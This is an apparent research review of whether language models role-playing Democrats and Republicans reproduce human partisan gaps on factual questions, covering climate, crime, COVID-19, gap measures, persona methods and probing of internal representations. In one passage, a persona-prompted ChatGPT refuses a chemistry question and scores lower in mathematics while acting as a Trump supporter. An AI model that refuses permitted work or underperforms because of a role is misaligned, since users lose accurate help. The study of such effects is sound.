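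Researchers also need to check a model's cut-off date, because a developer can update the model without changing its name. Anesti and colleagues repeatedly asked their model about events after its cut-off date, most recently in December 2025, and its answers stayed the same.

### Climate

The partisan gap on climate is large and has not changed direction in the past decade. In the Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 75% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic said that climate change results from human activity, compared with 21% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. The gap was 54 percentage points, and it has been at least 46 in every Pew survey since 2016. The evidence clearly supports the answer most Democrats gave. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the research, called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Because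 the parties have stayed on the same sides under three presidents, an old training cut-off should reduce the accuracy of role-play less on climate than on the economy.

Early simulations failed for a different reason. In *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?*, Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer national surveys from 2017 and 2021 as respondents. Almost all personas with only demographic traits said that global warming was happening. About 73% of real adults said so, according to George Mason University's summary of the study (2024).

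A sample like that can show only a small partisan gap. Suppose 97% of the synthetic respondents believe in warming and half of all respondents are Republicans. Even if every doubter is a Republican, 94% of the Republicans still believe, so the gap can't exceed 6 points. The models reproduced presidential votes well, so their training had captured something about politics, but this apparently didn't carry over to a question with a well-known correct answer.

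The simulation improved when Lee and colleagues also told the model how important the person considered global warming, how often they discussed it, and whether they knew that scientists agree about it. GPT-4's accuracy then ranged from 53% to 91%, depending on the question. But these additions come close to giving the model the answer, because someone who considers global warming important almost certainly believes that it is happening.

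A newer study, *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether current models can simulate survey respondents from demographics and politics alone. It used the profiles of 978 people who had answered the same survey series in December 2024. Each prompt gave the person's age, race, gender, education, income, region, religiosity, ideology and party. Six models, including GPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, answered 20 questions for every profile.

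Kim and colleagues conclude that the models compress American opinion, making less concerned groups look more concerned and more concerned groups look less so. On average, the models' answers had 27.9% less variance than the human ones. However, that figure doesn't measure the partisan gap. Two real Republicans of the same age, income and region often disagree, whereas a model given the same profile twice will usually repeat its answer. This reduces the variance even if the model gets both parties' averages right.

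The results by ideology are more useful, although they aren't results by party. Kim and colleagues compared the models' errors for each ideological group with their errors for moderates. Here they are as points on a scale from 0 to 100, where a negative number means that the models made the group look less concerned about the climate than it is, relative to moderates:

| Ideology | Error relative to moderates |
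|---|---|
| Very liberal | −1.8 |
| Liberal | −2.9 |
| Conservative | +1.0 |
| Very conservative | −7.7 |

These numbers imply that the models compressed the gap between liberals and conservatives by about 4 points but exaggerated the gap between the very liberal and the very conservative by about 6 points. These estimates are rough because the errors for the very liberal and for conservatives were too small to distinguish from zero.

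The results also depend on the model. Llama 3 overstated conservatives' concern about the climate, relative to moderates, by 7.5 points, while GPT-5 understated it by 2.7. With the same people and prompts, a researcher would therefore find conservatives much more concerned about the climate using Llama 3 than using GPT-5.

Most of this evidence is about climate opinion in general rather than factual belief. The 20 questions include how worried people are about global warming, which has no correct answer. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) uses a clearer test of factual belief, the false claim that a single eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity. Models judge the claim as participants in a US survey from early 2025, using profiles that include each person's attitudes and personal network. The models gave attitudes too much weight. If they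 treat party the same way, they will make partisans' factual beliefs look more predictable than they are.

### Crime

Every autumn, the polling company Gallup asks Americans whether there is more or less crime in the country than a year earlier. In October 2024, 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said there was more, the largest gap Gallup had recorded. A year later, with Trump in office, the Republican figure had fallen by 36 points, according to Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) put the Democratic figure at 46%. In *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) reports that in November 2026 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say crime had risen.

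| Survey | President | Republicans saying "more crime" | Democrats saying "more crime" | Gap (Republicans minus Democrats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Biden | 90% | 29% | +61 |
| October 2025 | Trump | 54% | 46% | +8 |
| November 2026 | Trump | 35% | 45% | −10 |

Crime was falling during this period. FBI data show a 4.5% decrease in 2024, according to Gallup. Asher writes that every type of violent and property crime fell in 2025, and that the national survey of crime victims, which includes unreported crimes, also found a decline. Asher expects the trend to continue in 2026. So Democrats were closer to the official record in 2024, and Republicans were closer by 2026. A change in how well informed each party was probably doesn't explain this switch. In 27 of the 32 years that Asher examined, supporters of the president's party were less likely to say that crime had risen.

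"Crime" is a vague word, as Asher points out, and one person may be thinking of murder while another is thinking of car break-ins. Both were falling, so the answer that crime was rising nationally is still wrong, but two respondents may disagree partly because they are answering different questions.

No published simulation appears to have asked models playing Democrats and Republicans whether crime is rising. Simulations that touch on crime tend to cover policy opinions. The personas in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), for example, can include views on crime, guns and the death penalty. A model could reproduce those views perfectly and still misrepresent what Democrats and Republicans believe about the crime rate.

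The missing experiment would be a demanding test of the training cut-off. A model that perfectly reproduced the answers of October 2024 would show a gap of +61 points. If it were used to simulate the November 2026 survey, it would be wrong by 71 points and would show the wrong party as more likely to say crime had risen. Telling the model that Trump was president might not be enough, because a model that had learned only the general rule about presidents would have reversed the gap too early. In October 2025, nine months into Trump's term, Republicans were still slightly more likely than Democrats to say crime had risen.

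### Health

The best evidence on health comes from an old model, GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used it to predict how liberals and conservatives would divide over COVID-19. On climate, a model may have seen decades of polls broken down by party and simply repeat them, but GPT-3 could not have memorised polls about a disease that emerged after its training text ended. It could only extrapolate from older arguments about subjects such as vaccines, personal freedom and trust in government. Nobody could repeat this test with a current model, which will have seen years of writing about the pandemic.

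GPT-3 is a base model, so Kozlowski and colleagues gave it the beginning of a text to continue. The conservative version opened with a speaker who was a lifelong Republican, had proudly voted for Trump in 2016 and thought the Democrats had been a disaster for the country. The liberal version swapped the parties and replaced Trump with Hillary Clinton. Both versions continued with a sentence about how the COVID-19 pandemic had become a big political issue, then introduced a specific controversy, such as whether face masks should be mandatory. The text usually ended with words like "I believe this is a", and the model supplied the rest.

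The researchers covered 49 issues with 179 different wordings. They ran each wording 500 times for each side, which produced 179,000 answers. To score them, they used software that represents a phrase as a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar lists. The score for most questions was

score = similarity to "good idea" − similarity to "bad idea"

An answer of "great plan" with a similarity of 0.90 to "good idea" and 0.82 to "bad idea" would score 0.08, the difference between the two. If the liberal answers to a question scored higher on average than the conservative ones, Kozlowski and colleagues counted this as a prediction that liberals would be more favourable. They then checked whether surveys from 2020, including Gallup's, showed a gap in the same direction.

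The model got the direction of the gap right in 84% of cases, while guessing would be right about half the time. It correctly predicted that liberals would be more willing to get vaccinated and more supportive of mask mandates, but wrongly predicted that conservatives would be more supportive of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars. Its predictions about school closures were inconsistent, because it predicted that liberals would be more likely to favour both keeping schools open and moving classes online.

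The model did noticeably worse on questions of fact. Its simulated liberals and conservatives did not clearly differ on whether masks slow the spread of the virus. Simulated conservatives were more likely than simulated liberals to say the virus was dangerous, the reverse of the gap among real people. The virus went on to kill more than a million Americans. The model showed no partisan gap on whether the virus came from a laboratory until the prompt mentioned that it had originated in China. Simulated conservatives were then more likely than simulated liberals to say it came from a laboratory. Scientists have not settled that question, so we can't use it to judge which side was right.

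Kozlowski and colleagues investigated the mistake about danger by asking the model to justify its answers. Simulated conservatives who feared the virus often described it as a foreign bioweapon, while simulated liberals who didn't fear it expressed confidence in government and science. This was a reasonable extrapolation from the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when Republicans were more worried than Democrats. But the party out of power was more worried both times, under Barack Obama in 2014 and Donald Trump in 2020, much as with crime and the economy. Perhaps the model had learned which party fears foreign threats but not how much this depends on who is president.

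The direct question about masks produced no clear gap, but simulated conservatives who opposed mask mandates often argued in their justifications that masks don't work. The model seems to have produced this factual claim mainly as support for a political position.

The 84% figure covers only the direction of each gap, so a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one. The personas were also very partisan, and the effects were generally weaker without the prompt's sentence about voting for Trump or Clinton. Kozlowski and colleagues wrote their prompts after the pandemic had divided the parties, and they described each issue as controversial. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could often predict which side each party would take, but not that it could have predicted which issues would become partisan.

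### Do older arguments produce larger gaps?

Among humans, partisan gaps aren't consistently larger on subjects that people have argued about for decades. Americans have argued about crime for as long as they have argued about climate, yet the crime gap fell from 61 points to 10 in two years and changed direction. A sizable divide over COVID-19 appeared by March 2020, within weeks of the first American cases. A model might still show larger gaps on long-debated subjects, because it has more partisan text about them to learn from.

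The existing studies of models can't show which subjects have the largest gaps, because they used different measures, models and personas. Chuang and colleagues measured the gap as a percentage of the true value, Kim and colleagues measured errors on a scale of climate concern, and Kozlowski and colleagues counted how often the direction was correct.

The COVID-19 study offers the closest to a fair comparison between older and newer issues. Before turning to the pandemic, Kozlowski and colleagues gave GPT-3 similar prompts on 37 questions about established issues such as abortion, immigration and climate change. It got 35 right, or 95%, compared with 84% on COVID-19. This fits the idea that models do better on older arguments, but the two percentages were calculated slightly differently, and most of the questions concern policy. It is also unclear whether GPT-3 captured the older arguments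 better or just reproduced polls from its training data.

A proper test would ask one model factual questions about old and new subjects, using the same personas throughout. If the developer had published the training text, researchers could also count how often each subject appeared in it. Crime would be a good first subject, because Gallup's decades of polls show the direction of the partisan gap under each president.

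## Do simulated gaps match the size of human ones?

Simulated gaps usually don't match the size of human ones. When recent models answer policy questions as Democrats and Republicans, most put the parties much further apart than real partisans are. Other simulations make the gap too small, as ChatGPT's agents did in 2023. Most of this evidence concerns opinions, because few researchers have measured the size of simulated gaps on factual questions, and there are reasons to expect those gaps to be different.

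### Three ways to compare a simulation with people

The simplest measure is the error in the overall percentage: the share of all synthetic respondents who give an answer, minus the share of all humans who give it. A simulation can pass this test and still get the partisan gap badly wrong. Suppose unemployment has fallen under a Democratic president, and a survey asks 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans whether it has. In this invented example, these percentages answer yes:

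| | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Simulation | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |

The simulation is 10 points too high for Democrats and 10 points too low for Republicans. These errors cancel out in the overall figure, which is exactly right, but they make the simulated gap twice the human one.

Dividing the simulated gap by the human gap gives a ratio of 2 here, so the simulated gap is twice as large as it should be. A ratio of 1 means the gap has the right size, a ratio between 0 and 1 means it is too small, and a negative ratio means the parties are the wrong way round. This measure can also mislead when the human gap is small. If the human gap is 1 point and the simulated gap is 4, the ratio is 4 although the error is only 3 points. The ratio also misses errors that affect both parties equally. If 90% of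 synthetic Democrats and 70% of synthetic Republicans answered yes, the ratio would be 1, even though both parties would be 30 points too well informed.

The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions of answers. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move along the scale. Suppose real Republicans spread themselves evenly over a five-point scale from "fell a lot" to "rose a lot", while every synthetic Republican picks the middle option. The averages are the same, so the partisan gap could be exactly right. But to match the humans, 20% of the synthetic answers would have to move to each end of the scale (two steps) and 20% to each option next to the middle (one step). The distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1, or 1.2 steps per respondent.

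With only two answer options, the Wasserstein distance is the difference in percentages. Researchers need to calculate it separately for each party because the parties' errors can otherwise cancel out here as well.

### Synthetic partisans who are too far apart

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (September 2026) tested whether AI-generated answers can duplicate the results of high-quality polls. They used digital twins, which are personas built from detailed information about particular real people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the researchers also report that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and to portray some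 answers as nearly universal.

Those two errors can occur together. If 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans hold a view, and a simulation reports 95% and 5%, the gap grows from 40 points to 90. But if nearly all simulated members of both parties give the same answer, as happened with belief in global warming in the early climate simulations, the gap almost disappears.

Pew has a stake in human surveys. Two days before the report came out, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. However, academics have found similar problems.

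*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) gave models the profiles of more than 17,000 people from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, and had them predict each person's answers to 30 policy questions on topics such as abortion, guns and immigration. The paper is an unfinished draft. Its abstract mentions 18 models, but the results tables list about 30.

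Shor and colleagues compared the percentage of synthetic respondents in each party who supported a policy with the percentage of real ones. In the typical model, the median error was 12 points for Democrats and 28 for Republicans. Every model was less accurate for Republicans, which fits Pew's finding.

The parties' errors also partly cancelled out, as in the invented example. GPT-3.5's average error was 17.6 points for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans. The average error for the whole sample was 10 points, but it would have been about 21 if these errors had always gone in the same direction.

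To measure the distance between the parties, Shor and colleagues used all 30 answers to place each real and synthetic respondent on one left–right scale. Of the 27 models for which they report this distance, 26 put the parties too far apart. In the typical model, the gap was about three times as large as among humans. Here are six of the models:

| Model | Individual answers correct | Simulated gap divided by human gap |
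|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 3.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 1.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 65% | 1.2 |

Shor and colleagues don't precisely define their polarization figure, so the last column is based on the assumption that it is the percentage by which the simulated gap exceeds the human one.

Tulu 3 was wrong about individuals more often than the other five models, yet it came closest to the human gap. To see how this can happen, suppose again that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy. A model that always picks the likelier answer for a person's party will be right about 70% of individuals, but it will show every Democrat in favour and every Republican against, a gap of 100 points instead of 40. A model that answers yes for a random 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans will get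 the gap exactly right, but it will be right about only 58% of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So a developer who tries to maximize accuracy for individuals may well make the simulated partisan gap less accurate.

The measure also affects which party a model portrays less accurately. On the left–right scale, 18 of the 27 models were further off for Democrats than for Republicans, the opposite of the result for individual policies, so we should be careful about claiming that models portray Democrats more accurately.

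Shor and colleagues also warn that models are less reliable for rare groups such as Black Republicans. Their figures for GPT-3.5 only partly support this. The median error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans, so party seems to have mattered more than rarity. But the model correctly identified the majority view among Black Republicans on only half of the issues, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The sample included just 121 Black Republicans, so the human percentages for that group are uncertain.

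Earlier work also raised the worry about exaggeration. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 adopt personas with demographic and political traits and report feelings towards social and political groups. According to Shor and colleagues, the study found that the model could reproduce overall averages but not the links between people's traits and their opinions, that it overstated polarization, and that its answers changed when the developer updated it. Shor and colleagues complain that later papers have mostly cited the study as evidence that models reproduce averages well.

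### Synthetic partisans who are too close together

Verasight has published a series of tests of synthetic samples. The company sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to look for faults. Its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes an error in the opposite direction, in which a simulator pulled every group towards an even split. The error was 6.6 points for the whole sample, 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans.

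Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy. A simulator that moves each party's support halfway towards 50% will report 65% and 35%. The gap falls from 60 points to 30, while overall support stays at 50% if the parties are the same size.

Large errors for each party and a small overall error can therefore occur whether the simulated gap is too wide or too narrow. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, by Morris and Leff, summarizes Verasight's earlier tests, in which synthetic samples were off by about 4 points overall and by about 10 points on average for subgroups, with some errors as large as 30. Errors of that size are a problem for anyone studying subgroups, but they can't be used to determine whether the simulated parties were too far apart or too close together.

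In the first of these tests, Verasight surveyed 1,500 American adults in June 2025 and turned each person's demographic and political traits into a short description. GPT-4o-mini then predicted how someone with those traits would answer. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns tried to improve on this by using GPT-5 with chain of thought and adding each person's voting record and one of their attitudes. The changes did not reliably help. The models could approximate answers to common poll questions, but they failed on most new ones and on subgroups.

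Verasight also tested synthetic data against the results of the 2026 Senate elections. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points in 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. (Both are root mean squared errors, which give extra weight to large misses.) But an election margin is an overall figure, and a simulation could get it right while exaggerating the differences between Democrats and Republicans on every issue.

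The direction of the error also seems to vary by topic. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics including health, employment and crime. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and their answers rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Sometimes two models distorted the same group differently on the same question.

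Ratto also tried giving every group the survey's average answer. This makes every gap zero, yet it was more accurate than the models. The models may compare better on political parties, which Ratto did not study. The groups in that study differed by traits such as sex, age, education and income. Democrats and Republicans often disagree much more than men and women do, so zero would be a poor guess for the gap between them. On the causes of climate change, for instance, it would be off by 54 points. Still, anyone who publishes a simulated gap should check that it is closer to the true gap than zero is.

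### What could produce opposite errors?

One possible cause is how researchers turn a model's probabilities into answers. Always recording the more likely answer widens the gap, just as always guessing the more common answer in a person's party does. Recording the probabilities themselves avoids this, but they can be too close to even, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in base models. Using such probabilities would put both parties close to 50% and shrink the gap.

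The size of the gap also depends on what the persona includes. If the persona gives only a party, the model has to rely on what it has learned about that party in general, so it may give every Republican the standard Republican answer. Adding more information doesn't always solve this. Shor and colleagues gave models several other characteristics of each respondent, but party still had far too much influence on the answers. Leaving party out would give it too little influence, because the model would have to infer it from traits such as age and region, which predict party only loosely.

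Too little variation within a simulated party can make the partisan gap look too large or too small. In December 2025, Verasight put questions from other pollsters and market researchers to 2,000 adults and to a matching synthetic sample. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* shows that people chose some answer options that the model almost never picked. On a factual question, the missing option could easily be "don't know". Bullock and colleagues paid people to admit when they didn't know an answer, and showed that many partisans who answer wrongly are guessing. A simulation without "don't know" would make this uncertainty look like disagreement.

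Too much knowledge shrinks the simulated gap instead, and this is where factual questions differ most from opinion questions. Some models answer factual questions far more accurately than the people they are supposed to imitate. *synthetic respondents*, a set of research notes on Willem Sleegers's website, lists this problem as "hyper-accuracy distortion". If a model gives the correct unemployment rate in both roles, its simulated gap is zero. The question of whether to build a border wall has no correct answer to recall, so the model has to rely on what it knows about the party.

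The threefold exaggeration in the study by Shor and colleagues may not apply to factual beliefs. But on obscure facts, or ones the parties constantly argue about, the model may still repeat the party line and widen the gap. Pew's report has a chapter on how synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge, which suggests that pollsters see knowledge as a separate problem from opinion.

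Each cause needs a different remedy. To restore variation, a researcher can record probabilities instead of single answers, or train the model further on real survey responses. *synthetic respondents* describes a study in which training on World Values Survey responses improved the match with human answers by 34%, but every model's answers were still less diverse than people's. Making a model answer like someone who knows less is harder. A researcher can specify in the prompt that the person rarely follows the news, but the model must then predict which mistakes such a person would make, and it may rely on a stereotype.

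### Replacing the label with a life story

Democrats write much of the text about Republicans, and vice versa, so a model told to answer as a Republican might answer as Democrats imagine Republicans would. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) call this shallow binding, as opposed to deep binding, in which the model answers as a real member of the group would. They cite Wang and colleagues, who found that models given demographic labels tend to echo how outsiders talk about a group.

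Kang and colleagues replaced the labels with long invented interviews. They gave a base model open-ended questions from an American oral history project, and the model made up a person's answers one at a time. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. For example, someone who had grown up in one state could not later claim to have always lived in another. It also rejected stray computer code and other irrelevant text. The researchers produced about 40,000 interviews, which averaged about 2,500 tokens. Some reached 5,000, about ten times the average length in earlier work.

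The researchers used base models because an assistant's voice tends to be more uniform, and often liberal, professional and cautious. After generating each interview, they gave the invented person a demographic survey that included political affiliation. They could then match the invented people to participants in real studies.

The tests covered how Democrats and Republicans rate each other on traits such as morality and intelligence, whether people expect each party to undermine democracy for its own benefit, and what people think the other side thinks of them. Humans make systematic errors in these perceptions. For example, they overestimate the other party's willingness to subvert democracy, and they think the other side holds more extreme views of both parties than it does.

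These beliefs are closer to factual beliefs than most policy opinions are. A Democrat's estimate of how many Republicans would ignore a court ruling can be compared with what Republicans say about themselves, although Republicans may not answer candidly. A simulation could match each party's policy positions and still not reproduce the errors in these estimates.

Among human respondents, Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings of the Democratic Party's supporters differed by 1.63 points on the survey's scale, and their average ratings of the Republican Party's supporters differed by 1.61. Both gaps are large, at more than twice the typical spread of ratings within a group. Kang and colleagues report that the interviews brought the models' answers up to 87% closer to the human ones, measured by Wasserstein distance, and produced gaps of similar size. The length and consistency of the interviews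 both contributed.

The 87% figure is the best case, not the average. It is also unclear whether the method can reproduce mistaken beliefs about unemployment or crime, where the model's own knowledge could interfere. Still, it is the most promising remedy for stereotyping, because Kang and colleagues tested it on questions where insiders' answers are known to differ from outsiders' guesses.

Digital twins, by contrast, use information about real people, and their results vary a lot. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with the people they are based on and describes five systematic distortions. According to *synthetic respondents*, the average correlation between twins and humans was only 0.20 across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking and 0 no relationship. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*,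 likewise reports that twins don't yet replicate the views of the individuals they represent.

Kinzinger (2026) got much better results with data from a long-running German household survey. The best setup predicted 78.8% of held-out answers correctly, with a correlation of 0.59. It may be easier to predict a person's remaining answers in the same survey than their behaviour in a new experiment, which could explain much of the difference. However, neither figure measures a partisan gap, and Pew's twins still exaggerated the differences between groups despite their detailed profiles.

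### The order of the traits

Reordering the information in a prompt can change the result. Shor and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with the demographic and ideological traits of 200 respondents, shuffling the order of the traits 100 times without changing the wording. On 13 of the 30 policy questions, the highest estimate of public support was at least 10 points above the lowest. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

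Those are the extremes of 100 runs, and most runs were much closer together. The standard deviation was about 2 points for a typical question and 4 points for the abortion question. Some of the variation may be random rather than caused by the order, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, and the results don't separate the two. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones may be more stable. But the simulated gap is the difference between two estimates, so if the order affects Democrats and Republicans differently, the gap could change by more than either party's figure.

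Besides order, researchers choose the model, the persona's traits, the wording and the way they record answers. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, shows that just a few such decisions can dramatically change how well a synthetic sample matches human data. Many of the options are defensible, so a researcher could try several in good faith and keep the one that best fits a known poll. That setup might still fail on a question with no poll to check it against. It would be safer to choose the prompts before looking at the human answers, run all of them, and publish the full range of partisan gaps they produce.

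## Does a partisan role change the model's reasoning or only its answers?

For settled facts, a role prompt seems to change what a model says more than how it represents the facts internally. Most of the evidence comes from models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin. These models state outdated science in character but usually retract it when challenged. Political roles may also affect the internal representations. In a recent experiment on disputed political claims, a model's internal signal for truth became politically slanted when the model played a member of a party. Nobody appears to have examined a model's internal representations while it answered a factual survey question as a Democrat or a Republican, so it is still unclear whether partisan gaps reflect a change in those representations or only in the answers.

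### Three explanations for the same wrong answer

Suppose a model answering as an ordinary assistant correctly says that US unemployment fell between 1980 and 1988, but when told to answer as a strong Democrat, it says unemployment rose. The model might be performing, giving the wrong answer because the character would, while the correct figures remain available inside it. If so, it should drop the claim easily when someone questions it, and it shouldn't use the claim to work out other things, such as whether employers found it harder to hire in 1988 than in 1980.

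Alternatively, the role might change how the model weighs evidence, as motivated reasoning does in people. To test this, researchers can put the evidence in the prompt, so that the model's memory doesn't matter, and choose evidence that is easy to misread. In this invented example, some cities have banned people from carrying handguns in public:

| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 150 | 50 |
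| Cities without a ban | 45 | 5 |

In the table, crime fell in 75% of cities with a ban and 90% of cities without one. But there are four times as many cities with a ban, so crime fell in more than three times as many of them. A simulated Democrat who stops after comparing these counts will conclude that bans work. Swapping the column headings reverses the correct answer and gives the simulated Republican a reason to stop early. If each persona makes more mistakes when the correct answer is awkward for its party, the role may be changing how the model weighs evidence, since a persona that is just bad at arithmetic would do badly on both versions. The test still can't rule out a performance, because a model that imitates biased people well will also imitate their mistakes.

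The role might instead change which facts the model retrieves. When playing a Democrat, it might recall factory closures and the deep recession of 1982 but not the national unemployment rate for 1988. Every detail it mentions could be true. In that case, putting the official figures in the prompt should close most of the gap. It might not if the model is performing or weighing evidence selectively.

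These processes can also occur together. In the experiment by Chuang and colleagues, an opinion about Barack Obama's record changed the agents' numbers mainly when the agents used chain of thought, but we can't tell from this whether they were recalling different facts or writing an argument for the number their character would give.

### Motivated reasoning with and without a persona

Dash and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) describe that work as showing that traits such as political affiliation and gender affect how models perform on tasks. They asked whether the pressures that bias people would also bias a model without such traits.

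They repeated four political science experiments, originally run on 8,558 people, with ten models from five developers. One experiment was about the Energy Independence Act of 2007. Its designers told some participants which parties supported the law and that they would later have to justify their own party affiliation. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which should encourage accuracy. People who expected to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position, while expecting to justify an opinion of the law changed little. The other experiments covered fracking, carbon nanotubes, oil drilling, immigration, taxes and education.

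Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and checked whether average support rose and fell across the experimental conditions as it had among humans. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The highest score was 0.53. Of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, 18 had too many missing answers to use. Only 3 of the other 22 showed a positive correlation clearly above chance.

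So these models don't seem to respond to such pressures the way people do, but two problems weaken the evidence. Each experiment had just 12 to 26 conditions, so a moderate correlation could easily fall short of statistical significance, as GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.50 did on fracking and nanotubes. Some models also declined to answer in the very conditions where motivated reasoning should appear. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku had high rates of missing answers only when the prompt encouraged party loyalty.

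The result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Dash and colleagues, either. An ordinary assistant has no party affiliation, so it has nothing to defend when asked to justify one. A smaller check is harder to reconcile, because Pate and colleagues gave some of the models demographic personas and still saw no human-like pattern. But that check covered only the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, and nanotubes are not much of a partisan issue. All four experiments measured opinions rather than factual beliefs.

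People who reason out of loyalty should also be slow to give in to those who disagree with them. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models play 341 real participants, based on their demographics and personality traits, and rate true and false statements about immigration and about oil and fuel. The models then saw other people's ratings and could change their own. Eleven of the 12 models followed their peers' ratings more closely than the human participants had, although the difference was statistically clear for only eight.

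### Personas that lower accuracy

A role can also affect answers to questions unrelated to it. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave four models 19 personas, including a lifelong Democrat, a lifelong Republican, an Obama supporter and a Trump supporter. The models answered questions from 24 datasets on subjects such as physics, law, mathematics and programming. On ethics questions, ChatGPT scored 27% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

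Some of the errors were open refusals. Playing a Trump supporter, ChatGPT declined to answer a chemistry question on the grounds that it believed in supporting the president's policies rather than focusing on scientific knowledge. But refusals made up less than 11% of the political personas' errors. On the college mathematics questions that ChatGPT answered in both roles, the Trump supporter still scored 39% lower. That result comes from a single run with one version of the prompt.

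This looks like damaged reasoning, but the model could also be acting out the persona. One of the three prompts included an instruction that responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". A model that associates Trump supporters with poor mathematics would be following that instruction when it got the answers wrong.

The attempts to remove the bias support the same conclusion. Telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as no less competent than anyone else made little or no difference. Adding relevant expertise to the role did help, for example by changing "a physically disabled person" to a physically disabled lawyer for legal questions. The model evidently still had the ability, and a different role brought it out. But Gupta and colleagues tried these remedies on only two pairs of personas, and all four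 models in the study are now long out of date. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, showed a bias for 42% of the personas, compared with at least 80% for the others.

A model can learn to write whatever argument leads to the required answer, so its chain of thought may not show where its reasoning goes wrong. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short rationale and then predict a particular person's answer to a political question. The training rewarded the right format, length and answer, but not sound reasoning. One question was whether it is a big problem if some people have more of a chance in life than others. Before training on a right-leaning American's answers, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote that everyone deserves an equal shot. Afterwards, it wrote that some inequality is needed as an incentive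 for hard work. That is a matter of opinion, so neither answer is an error. But if a partisan persona persuasively explains why unemployment rose, we can't assume that the explanation is how the model reached its answer.

### Finding a partisan direction inside a model

Because performance and bias can produce the same text, some researchers examine what happens inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each one. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

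p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, 3 and 1, the probe has learned weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and b is zero. The total is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, so p is about 0.88. A probe trained to recognise Republican text would therefore give this text an 88% probability of being Republican.

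The probe's weights also define a direction: moving the activations along it raises the probe's score, and moving them the other way lowers it. In steering, researchers move the activations at one layer while the model is writing, and the later layers compute from the changed activations. This tests whether changing the information about party changes what the model writes, whereas a successful probe shows only that the activations contain that information.

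Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to look for a partisan direction in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model answered correctly 64.4% of the time. Tam also trained a probe on the activations at each layer. The layer 18 probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, and many tweets have no partisan content, but Tam concludes that the model encodes more about party than its answers show.

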